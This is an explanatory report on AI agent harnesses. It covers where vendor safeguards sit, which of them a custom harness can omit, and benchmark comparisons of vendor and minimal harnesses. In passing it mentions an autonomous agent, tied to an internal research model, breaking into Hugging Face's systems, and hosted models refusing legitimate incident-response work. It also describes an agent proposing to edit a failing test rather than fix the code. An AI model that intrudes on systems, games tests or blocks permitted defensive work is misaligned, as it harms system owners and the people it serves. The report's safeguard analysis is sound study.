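# Custom agent harnesses and vendor safeguards: what still holds when someone runs an AI model behind their own code

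## What an agent harness does and where safeguards can sit

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose steps towards a goal. Someone asks for a bug fix, an expense claim or a sorted folder, and the program opens files, runs commands and reads the results until it finishes or needs more information from the user. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. Every agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, which is an ordinary program that sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model.

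Companies that sell agents put some safeguards in the harness, some on their own servers, and some in the model itself. The location matters because a programmer can write a new harness or change an existing one, and can then choose whether to keep the protections the vendor built into the original harness.

### The model, the harness and the tool call

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. It processes text as tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The software developer Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time. The conversation usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions, sometimes hundreds of lines long, that the user does not see.

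Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines a harness as the scaffolding around a model, consisting of the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. Some writers call it a "scaffold". A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness describes each tool in the prompt. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in text or structured data that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The call does nothing by itself, because "the model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*).

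The harness then runs a cycle called the agent loop. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a version in which the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the code on its own side, sends back the output, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the OpenAI engineer Bolin writes that one user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes an ordinary message and the loop ends. Willison estimates that a simple loop needs only a few dozen lines of code. A harness that consists of little more than the loop and one or a few tools is a minimal agent.

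The harness usually runs on the user's computer and the model on the provider's. They communicate through the API, a paid interface that lets any program, including a customer's own harness, send requests to the provider's model. An API key, a secret string of characters, identifies the account to bill. Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs on the user's machine, also reaches its model through an API. Users can configure it to use a different server that accepts requests in the same format.

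Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers and sends their output straight back to the model. The harness has to perform every other action, including any that touches the user's own files.

### Tidying a folder, step by step

Suppose a user types "tidy my Downloads folder". Vendors advertise this job. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) gives sorting and renaming downloads as its first example, and Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them* has a ready-made request for a cluttered desktop.

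The harness builds the prompt from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. A check at this stage can already block the request. In Cowork, for example, the user chooses which folders Claude may see, and if Downloads is not one of them, Claude can neither read nor edit it.

The prompt then travels to the provider's servers with a key or login that identifies the account. The provider can reject requests from accounts it has suspended. It can run a client check, which tests whether the request comes from the provider's official harness. It can also run a classifier, a separate AI system that judges whether a request or answer is dangerous and can block or redirect it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes how OpenAI adds such layers to a model it has already trained to respond safely. These provider-side safeguards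 all run on the provider's machines, whichever harness sends the request.

The text then reaches the model. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training can give the model a tendency to decline harmful requests, called a trained refusal, but a request about a messy folder should not trigger one. Training can also teach a model to check with the user before acting. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to stop and ask. So the model might ask about duplicates, but more probably it writes a tool call to list the folder's contents.

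The model's answer passes back through the provider's servers, where a classifier can examine it, before it reaches the harness. At this point the folder is still unchanged. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists four things a harness can check before it runs anything: whether the tool is known, whether the arguments are valid, whether the action needs the user's approval, and whether the path is inside the workspace. If the action needs approval, the harness stops at an approval step, where it asks a person or a second model.

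If the tool call passes, the harness hands the command to the operating system, which runs a program that reads the folder. At this point the computer's own limits apply, including ordinary file permissions and often a sandbox. In a sandbox, the operating system or a container (a walled-off environment within the computer) restricts which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools users plug in from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. For a folder on a cloud drive, the drive's login and sharing rules would also apply.

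The harness adds the list of file names to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. With the names in its prompt, the model writes more tool calls to make a folder for invoices and move eleven files into it. Each call goes through the same steps and checks, and the loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call, perhaps a summary of where the files went.

A check could have stopped this request in four places: the harness, the provider's servers, the model's weights, and the computer or service the agent acts on. Anthropic divides an agent slightly differently, into model, harness, tools and environment, and calls each a potential point of oversight. That list has no separate entry for the provider's servers, but they need one because checks there still run when a customer switches to a different harness, and the provider can add or change those checks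 without retraining the model.

The information available also differs by place. The harness and the operating system have the actual command and path, but very little information about the user's purpose. The provider has the conversation, which may reveal that purpose, but only the text that the harness sends. Anthropic points out that Claude never receives the code behind a customer's tool, only the customer's description of it and the result the customer's program returns. Neither the model nor a classifier can confirm from these that the tool did what the customer described.

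Safeguards in a single place can also have gaps. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) identifies incomplete coverage as the main potential problem with safeguards in the agent projects it examines. In such cases, a project may protect one route to the command line or a stored password but leave another route to similar powers less clearly restricted.

### Who controls each place

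Control depends on whose harness and whose model the user runs.

| Place | Vendor's product | Own harness, vendor's API | Own harness, open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Vendor; the user picks among its settings | User | User |
| Servers that run the model | Vendor | Vendor | User |
| Model's weights | Vendor | Vendor | User, who can retrain the model |
| Computer or service acted upon | Its owner | Its owner | Its owner |

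The line between a vendor's product and a user's own harness is less clear than it looks in the table. Codex CLI is open source, so anyone can make a fork, a separate copy that they maintain and can change. Once a user edits their fork, it is their own harness.

A customer using a vendor's API controls nearly everything that happens before the request leaves their machine. In OpenAI's interface, according to Bolin, the server determines the content of the system message and the order of the prompt's opening items, while the client determines the tools and the instructions. The customer can therefore leave out any safeguard that sits in the harness. Eric, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2026), builds a small working agent with no approval step, and mentions approval for destructive operations among the features that commercial products add. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published a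 harness in which the sandbox is a plugin that developers can replace by editing a configuration file, without changing the source code. This is an ordinary convenience for developers, who want interchangeable parts.

The sandbox complicates the table's last row a little. The harness often requests the sandbox's limits from the operating system, so whoever controls the harness can leave that request out. Limits that an administrator sets on the machine itself apply to every harness that runs there.

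An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run on hardware they control. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain these two open-weight models to bypass their refusals, and that it could then neither add new protections nor withdraw access. Developers who want the protections that OpenAI's own servers provide have to rebuild them. OpenAI offers an open-weight classifier for this purpose, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, but developers decide whether to add any protections.

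In July 2026, a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, showed how this difference in control affects defenders. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an autonomous agent had compromised parts of the company's systems, and the response team used agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Hosted models refused some of this work, which Hugging Face attributed to safeguards that treated the material as offensive cyber activity. A provider's classifier relies mostly on text, and an attack log reads much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside providers. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted systems and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve.

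### Protecting the user, and protecting others from the user

Cowork asks before taking a significant action in order to protect the user. Anthropic warns that Claude can delete local files if instructed to, and that it may misinterpret instructions. Approval steps and workspace limits exist largely to guard against such accidents. They also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In that case, the user is not the attacker and wants the safeguard to work.

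Other safeguards protect other people from the user. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* calls these misuse safeguards, meaning technical measures developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which work on someone who already has access, from access safeguards, which keep would-be misusers off the system entirely. Trained refusals and classifiers are system safeguards, while denying someone an account is an access safeguard.

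Only safeguards against misuse have to withstand a hostile user. An approval step that protects users from their own mistakes gives them no reason to trick it, and removing it from their own harness mostly puts their own files at risk. It has to be clear and hard to switch off by accident. Someone who wants to break into a stranger's network has every reason to remove whatever stands in the way, and can keep trying as long as patience and money allow. If the check runs on that person's own computer, they can delete it, so an approval step in a harness is no defence against crime, though it is still useful for preventing mistakes.

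The two purposes can overlap. An agent's mistake can hurt strangers, as seems to have happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI associated the break-in with its own internal security evaluations, which it had run with reduced safeguards, and later identified an internal research model as the principal driver. A sandbox's purpose also depends on who owns the machine. On a personal laptop, it protects the owner from the agent. On a company laptop, it may also have to protect the company from the user, and it then needs to withstand the user's attempts to bypass it.

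### Five adversaries

Hostile users have very different means. The AI Security Institute advises developers to state which threat actors a safeguard is meant for and what they assume about those actors. Five types of actor are enough to distinguish the cases that matter for harnesses.

A novice with an official product installs Claude Code or Codex as the vendor ships it. The novice can type any request and change any available setting, but cannot write a program. All the vendor's safeguards are in place. It is hard to say how long someone remains a novice in this sense, because these products can write programs for them.

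A programmer with an API key writes or forks a harness, pays for the model under a real name, and decides what the harness checks, if anything. The provider still runs the servers, holds the weights, and can close the account.

Someone using false or bought accounts may have the same skills as the programmer, but the provider has the wrong information about them, and a ban costs them only the price of another account. This report treats resellers' customers, who reach a model through someone else's account, as the same adversary.

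Someone who runs an open-weight model downloads it and answers to no provider. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. Martin, in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found attackers already combining agentic offensive frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These frameworks are harnesses built for security testing that let a model operate hacking tools.

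An employee on a company-managed machine is a different kind of adversary, because the employer is the one at risk. The employee may want to steal data, or may only want to avoid approval prompts that slow the work down. Either way, the employer can set limits on the computer, the network and the company's accounts that the employee has no authority to change. Anthropic observes that an agent on a corporate laptop inside a company network can reach different data, with different stakes, than the same agent on a personal phone. If the employee moves the work to a personal phone, the employer's limits on the laptop no longer apply.

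## mini-SWE-agent: a working agent in about a hundred lines

mini-SWE-agent is a minimal agent that researchers at Princeton and Stanford released in July 2025. It gives the model a single tool, the command line. Its developers publish both the code and the scores that different models reach with it, so it is a good case for judging how much of an agent's ability comes from the harness.

### Where it came from

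The same group had already built SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability released in 2023. Its tasks are problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and has to fix the problem. A grading program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed, and the rest check that other features still work. In 2024 the group and OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that experienced programmers had reviewed.

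That year the group also released SWE-agent, a harness with tools and interfaces designed for models. A year later, models had improved so much that the group thought most of this was unnecessary. On mini-SWE-agent's package page, *Mini SWE Agent*, the developers ask: "What if our agent was 100x simpler, and still worked nearly as well?" A shell, the program that runs typed commands, can already search, display and edit files, so mini-SWE-agent offers only bash, a common shell. The model has to work out which commands to use.

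### The loop on an ordinary bug

One SWE-bench Verified task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. If a program called Django's standard login code without a username, the code queried the database even though the query could not find anyone. The programmer who fixed this added two lines that end the check early when the username or password is missing.

SWE-bench (2025) published the complete version 1 agent class, together with the prompt and settings for the benchmark. Without its error handling, the class amounts to this:

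```
history = [general instructions, bug report]
repeat:
    stop if the run has reached its step or cost limit
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    command = the one shell command in reply
    output = run command in a new shell
    stop if output begins with the completion line
    add output to history
```

The history starts with two messages. One gives general instructions, which tell the model to explain its reasoning and then give exactly one shell command in a marked block. The other contains the bug report and suggests an order of work: find the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the problem, edit the code, run the script again and try some unusual cases. It also tells the model not to change the project's tests.

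Before each model call, the harness checks that the run is within its limits (250 steps and three dollars on the benchmark). It then sends the whole history to the model and adds the reply to it. For the Django bug, the first reply might be a sentence about where login code usually sits, followed by a command that searches the project for the word "authenticate".

The harness extracts the command by searching the reply for a marked block. If it finds none, or more than one, it runs nothing and adds a message that the reply must contain exactly one command. The model receives that message on the next turn and can correct its reply.

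The harness then runs the command in a new shell, with a time limit of 60 seconds. Because every command gets its own shell, changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next, and the model has to name the folder each time. This is slightly inconvenient, but the harness doesn't have to keep a session open. Using separate shells also makes the sandbox easy to change. According to mini-swe-agent, a developer who wants commands to run in a container only has to replace the call that starts a process on the local machine with one that starts it in the container.

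The harness adds the output to the history, along with a number that shows whether the command succeeded. If the output exceeds 10,000 characters, the harness keeps only the first and last 5,000 and suggests a more selective command. The model now has a list of files that mention "authenticate", and the cycle repeats. Its next commands might display the login code, create and run a script that calls it without a username, insert the early exit, and run the script again to confirm that the query is gone.

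The model ends the run with a command whose output begins with a specific line of text, which the harness looks for at the start of every output. On the benchmark, the final command also prints the code changes, which the grading program takes as the answer. In August 2025, most models that solved a task did so in fewer than 50 steps, while failed runs often continued until they reached a limit.

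The same loop handles tasks other than fixing bugs. Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* reproduces a run in which the model had to find the starting number up to a million that gives the longest Collatz sequence. To get the next number in a Collatz sequence, you halve the current number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. The model listed the folder, searched it for existing code, wrote and ran a Python script, and stopped. It used four commands, and the script found the answer, 837,799, in about a second.

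The class has no approval step. Raschka lists four checks for a harness to make before it runs anything, and the class makes only a version of one, by checking the format of the reply. It then runs the command, even if the command deletes a folder.

### What the hundred lines leave out

The package page lists about 100 lines for the agent class and "a bit more" for the rest. An earlier description, mini-swe-agent's *The 100 line AI agent that solves GitHub issues & more*, put the rest at another 100 lines in total, covering the environment that runs commands, the connection to the model and the script that starts everything, so a working program takes roughly 200 lines. That excludes the benchmark's instructions to the model. In the August 2025 version, the instructions and settings together take up more lines than the agent class.

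The whole project is larger still. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives about 9,000 lines of Python, while *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) gives about 5,000. The latter studied the source code of eleven harnesses and describes its counts as approximate. The two figures probably include different files. Much of the additional code supports research work such as running hundreds of tasks at once, browsing recorded runs and using several kinds of container. Someone who wants an agent for their own use can leave most of it out.

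The 200 lines depend on a lot of other software. A library called LiteLLM translates requests into the formats of many model providers, and another called Jinja fills in the prompt templates. The operating system starts the processes, and the shell runs long-established utilities for searching and editing text. All of this is free to download or already on the machine, so a hosted model is the only component that a company can refuse to supply.

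Version 1 searched the text of the model's reply for the command. In version 2, the benchmark setup uses tool calling, so the command arrives as structured data. Version 1 also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero where the model allowed it, while version 2 does not set it. SWE-bench warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

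The loop has otherwise changed little. Barbaste and colleagues print a condensed form of version 2.4.5 in just over 20 lines. In it, one reply can contain several commands, which the harness runs in turn. Recent releases also limit the running time and stop after several malformed replies in a row.

The package page for version 2 still says that the agent does not need a model's tool-calling feature and can work with "literally any model". A provider that withheld tool calling as a safeguard would therefore not stop a customer from building an agent, because the customer's harness can read commands from ordinary text.

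### The scores, and what they measure

The developers reported a score of 65% on SWE-bench Verified when they released the agent in July 2025. The following month SWE-bench (2025) reached 66.6% by alternating between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 within the same run. The project then reported over 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, according to Willison, Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score in the official test of current models, at 76.8%.

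Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) continues the series. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran nearly all of its 88 entries on mini-SWE-agent, and several models from 2026 scored about 82%. By September the best had reached 97%. These are some of its results, all with mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | 9 min 37 s |
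| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | $0.10 | 4 min |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | $2.05 | 5 min 56 s |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.8% | $0.71 | 11 min 10 s |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | $2.42 | 7 min 22 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | $0.77 | 6 min 34 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.6% | $0.17 | 4 min 16 s |
| Command A | 7.8% | $0.21 | 3 min 48 s |

Scores here cover almost the whole possible range with one harness, so the differences must come mainly from the models. The rise over time also supports this, though less clearly, because version 2 changed the setup and different organisations ran the tests. Vals AI's score for Gemini 3 Pro is about two points higher than the project's own score for the same model, but that gap is small beside the rise from 65% to 97%. *ProgramBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild whole programs, uses mini-SWE-agent because it has no special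 tools or prompts that favour one model over another. The paper therefore attributes differences in performance to the models.

The table also suggests that someone can do without a vendor and lose little performance. Run with a couple of hundred lines of freely available code, GLM 5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used after its break-in, scored about as well as GPT-5.5.

The harness can still make a difference. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes tests with a different simple loop, which adds two editing tools to the shell. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded that harness in February 2026, along with the test environments and token limits. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who started with a shell-only agent and had software revise the harness. Extra tools and long-term memory raised the score,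 but changes to the system prompt alone did not. A bad setup can evidently hold a good model back, though mini-SWE-agent doesn't seem to on this benchmark. The few models that Vals AI ran in both mini-SWE-agent and commercial harnesses scored no higher in the commercial ones.

The benchmark has become a poor measure of skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some tests depend on details that are missing from the task description. In one case, the tests import a function by a particular name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

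OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from the problem descriptions. For the Django bug above, GPT-5.2 reproduced the programmer's fix exactly when given a fragment of the bug report.

These findings make the highest scores hard to interpret. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so if Vals AI used the same tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the answers. Either way, the improvement is in the model, since the harness stores nothing between tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score and recommends that others do the same. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark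 on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

Researchers have reused the harness for other tasks. *CrossSWE* (November 2026), a benchmark for work that spans several code projects, runs GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other recent models on mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6. It allows each run up to 300 steps and ten dollars.

### Other short agents, and how long they take to write

Several programmers have published agents of similar size for teaching. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, the SWE-agent team's tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, starts with an agent of about 60 lines and uses no outside packages except to reach the model. Barbaste and colleagues offer a 90-line example that follows ten of their 18 design recommendations.

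The agent in Bowne-Anderson's *How to Build a General-Purpose AI Agent in 131 Lines of Python* has four tools, which read, write and edit files and run shell commands. The shell makes the agent useful well beyond programming. Bowne-Anderson uses it to clean up a desktop and suggests sorting downloads and renaming photos. The program has no guardrails, token limits or system prompt. Bowne-Anderson warns that the shell tool could delete everything on the disk and advises readers to run the agent in a sandbox.

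The longest of these examples, from Huntley's (2025) workshop *how to build a coding agent*, has 300 lines and five tools. Huntley, who helps build the commercial coding agent Amp, tells the audience that such products are also a small amount of code in a loop and that "the model does all the heavy lifting". This fairly describes the loop but greatly understates the size of whole products, some of which contain hundreds of thousands of lines.

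The 131- and 300-line versions are longer partly because of their tools. Each tool needs a description for the model and a function to carry it out, whereas mini-SWE-agent uses the shell instead. Separate tools for reading and editing files do give the developer more places to put a check. A rule that allows reading but not writing is then simple to enforce, but it is much harder when the agent does both through arbitrary shell commands.

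Bowne-Anderson quotes another developer, Ivan Leo, who estimates that it takes 30 minutes to build an agent that can understand and edit a codebase. Huntley had an existing coding agent write a new one in the background during the talk. Both are teachers encouraging an audience to try, and neither timed a group of beginners. The 30-minute estimate also assumes someone who can already program and has an API key, and the result is a working loop with little protection against mistakes. Still, even if it took ten times as long, the work would fit within a working day. Huntley's demonstration suggests that programming ability is also becoming less necessary, since someone with an official coding agent can ask it to write another harness.

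### What longer harnesses add

Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, more than 200 times their figure for the whole mini-SWE-agent project. They conclude that most of the code in commercial and other large harnesses serves purposes other than completing the task, such as safety, convenience and letting users add features. They base this partly on reading the code and partly on benchmark scores. The scores allow only a rough comparison of performance because developers reported them for different models at different times.

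Some of the code in larger harnesses manages the conversation history. mini-SWE-agent resends the whole history at each step, so the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 50 steps sends about 1.3 million tokens and a run of 250 sends about 31 million. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but a long job can still fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. Larger harnesses summarise older parts of the conversation before that happens, and Codex also keeps notes from one session to the next.

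Other code deals with failures. OpenCode, an open-source harness, retries failed requests to the provider, waiting longer before each attempt. Google's Gemini CLI stops an agent that makes the same tool call five times in a row. Some harnesses also have special code for editing files. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has to edit files through shell commands, which a misplaced quotation mark can break. Aider, another open-source harness, supports 13 formats in which a model can write an edit, and Gemini CLI asks a model to repair an edit that does not match the file.

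A harness's interface can contain more code than its agent. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests, is its terminal, web and desktop programs and the kit that lets other software connect to it.

Permissions are the addition that matters most for safeguards, and they vary widely. Codex combines written rules about commands, a second model that reviews approval requests, and sandboxes for three operating systems. Pi has roughly 100,000 lines but no sandbox, because its developers decided against one. A reader can therefore tell little from a harness's length about how well it protects the user.

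Someone who writes their own harness can add these features gradually and need not write them all. *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI* (O'Mahony, 2025) describes a team that started with a ready-made framework and a chat window. The team gave the agent a tool for running tests, found that it sometimes proposed changing a failing test instead of the faulty code, and added instructions against this. They then added web search, access to current documentation and a sandbox for calculations. Finally, they imported Desktop Commander, another developer's tool that lets the agent edit files and run terminal commands. It comes with settings for which folders the agent may use and which commands to block, so the same few lines of code gave the agent access to the terminal and restricted that access.

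## What is lost by leaving a vendor's harness: the measurements

Someone who replaces Claude Code or Codex with their own short program gives up the vendor's approval steps, memory and interface. Their agent might also be less capable, since a vendor can tune its harness and models to each other. A large loss of capability would be a safeguard of sorts, because anyone who wanted the strongest agent would have to accept the vendor's harness and the checks inside it. If the loss is small, people have little reason beyond convenience and price to stay with the vendor's harness.

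One way to measure the loss is to run the same model on the same tasks in the vendor's harness and in a custom one. Because models choose their words partly at random, the same model in the same harness solves a slightly different set of tasks each time. In a small experiment, this variation can look like a difference between harnesses.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's harnesses

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs most of its tests in its own two general-purpose harnesses. Sceptics asked whether the models would perform better in Claude Code and Codex. Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026).

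The measure was the 50% time horizon, which METR defines as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Jurkovic compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain agent loop much like mini-SWE-agent's, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. Triframe does more work at each step. It calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate them, then runs the highest-rated action.

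Jurkovic used a method called the bootstrap to see how much chance could affect the results. A computer draws results at random from the real ones, putting each back before the next draw, until it has a sample as large as the original set. Some results appear several times in the sample and others don't appear at all. The computer calculates both time horizons from the sample, then repeats the process many times. A harness that is clearly better should come out ahead in nearly every sample.

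Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans towards METR's harness, but Jurkovic considers neither result statistically significant, since researchers usually require one side to win at least 95% of the time.

The Opus 4.5 result is more relevant to minimal agents. Triframe is more elaborate than Codex, which METR describes as a simple loop with a better file editor and much longer instructions. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct. Someone who moved GPT-5 from Codex to a bare loop might therefore do worse than the 14.5% suggests.

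Each agent could use up to 8 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or 16 million with GPT-5, whichever harness it ran in. This limit could have put harnesses that use more tokens at a disadvantage. Jurkovic plotted the scores agents would have had with smaller budgets and was somewhat worried that the curve for Claude Code had not levelled off. A second measurement with 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result, so the budget probably wasn't limiting Claude Code's score.

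Other conditions may have put the vendors' products at a disadvantage. Vendors design them for a person who checks in from time to time, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Jurkovic thinks small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve the vendors' results. OpenAI also had a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex. Jurkovic did not test it and doubts it would have more than doubled the time horizon, though that still leaves room for a substantial difference.

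### Comparing a new harness with a second run

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven newer models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. If switching harnesses changes the results no more than a rerun does, there is little reason to attribute the difference to the harness.

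Most of their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug fixes on which mini-SWE-agent became known. The table shows four models' results on the larger of their two task sets, which has 445 tasks they could score. Where they ran a combination twice, the table gives the average. The Claude Opus 5.5 row covers the 391 tasks that the model completed in all three harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
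|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code was 0.2 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points behind to 1.2 points ahead. Its lead was 2 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.9, for Claude Opus 5.5, the model most likely to benefit from Anthropic's own harness. That lead was not significant after Liu and Han corrected for the number of comparisons. It also disappeared on the 45 hardest tasks, where Opus 5.5 solved 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code.

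Switching harness changed the outcome on 13% of those 45 tasks in the median comparison, the same as rerunning the old harness. Switching model changed 26%. No harness seemed to have tasks that only it could reliably solve. When Liu and Han looked at tasks on which two harnesses had disagreed in both runs, the same harness had succeeded both times in 5 cases, and the other harness had succeeded the second time in 7.

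The tools inside the harness mattered little. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, and in a separate test removed the shell. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the hard set. It also did about as well with a release of Claude Code from a year earlier.

SWE-bench Verified could hide differences between harnesses, because a model that remembers the original fix can probably enter it through almost any of them. Liu and Han couldn't stop models from remembering fixes, but they cut off internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials. They also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, where no two harnesses differed by more than 2 points, and on 150 data-analysis tasks, where Claude Code scored best in the first run and worst in the second.

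The minimal agent mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, so the context window filled up in 11 of 45 hard trials with Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code and OpenCode, which summarise old material, lost at most one trial this way. Most of the 11 were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so this reduced the number of solved tasks only slightly. In another test, Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the other two.

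Other coding comparisons support the same conclusion, with less data. For *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a team at the research centre imec ran two open-weight models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Each combination of model and harness solved between 28 and 33 tasks. The team excluded runs in which agents using Pi got stuck repeating themselves until a four-hour limit stopped them, so Pi's figures are somewhat inflated.

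*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the open-source harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each harness ran two models once on each of 50 command-line tasks, for 300 trials in total. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harnesses solved 48%, 50% and 50% of tasks, and with MiniMax M2.5 they solved 38%, 46% and 46%. Differences between harnesses running the same model ranged from 0 to 8 points, and all but the largest had a 95% interval that comfortably included zero. In the paper's breakdown of failures, four of the six combinations of model and harness have one or two fewer solved tasks, which would widen the largest gap to 10 points. None of the harnesses is a vendor's own or a minimal agent, so the result mainly helps someone choosing among alternatives to a vendor's harness.

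Bug fixes of a few lines could also be too small to expose the limits of a simple harness. DeepSWE, which Datacurve released in May 2026, has much larger tasks, with reference solutions averaging 668 lines of code. According to Epoch AI, it contains 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, and Datacurve wrote them from scratch so that models would be less likely to have seen the answers. All the current entries run in mini-SWE-agent, four times each. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 led the first results with 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model. A strong model can evidently finish most of these longer tasks in a simple harness, though the leaderboard can't show whether it would have done better in Codex.

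### Where the harness made a large difference

The most striking result in favour of a vendor's harness comes from CORE-Bench. In its hardest version, an agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and must install everything the code needs, run it and answer questions about the results. A Princeton team includes the test in its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and originally ran it in a harness called CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini found that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and the team confirmed this in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

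| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The team then raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, after checking its answers by hand and removing one impossible task. The 42% score comes from the original automatic grading, so the fair comparison is still with 78%.

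*CORE-Bench Hard*, the team's leaderboard, lists a single run for each of these results. The percentages correspond to 45 tasks, so Opus 4.5 solved 16 more in Claude Code. In Liu and Han's tests, two runs on 45 coding tasks typically gave different results on about six. Those tasks were different, but a gap of 16 is very unlikely to be chance. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code, which could easily be chance.

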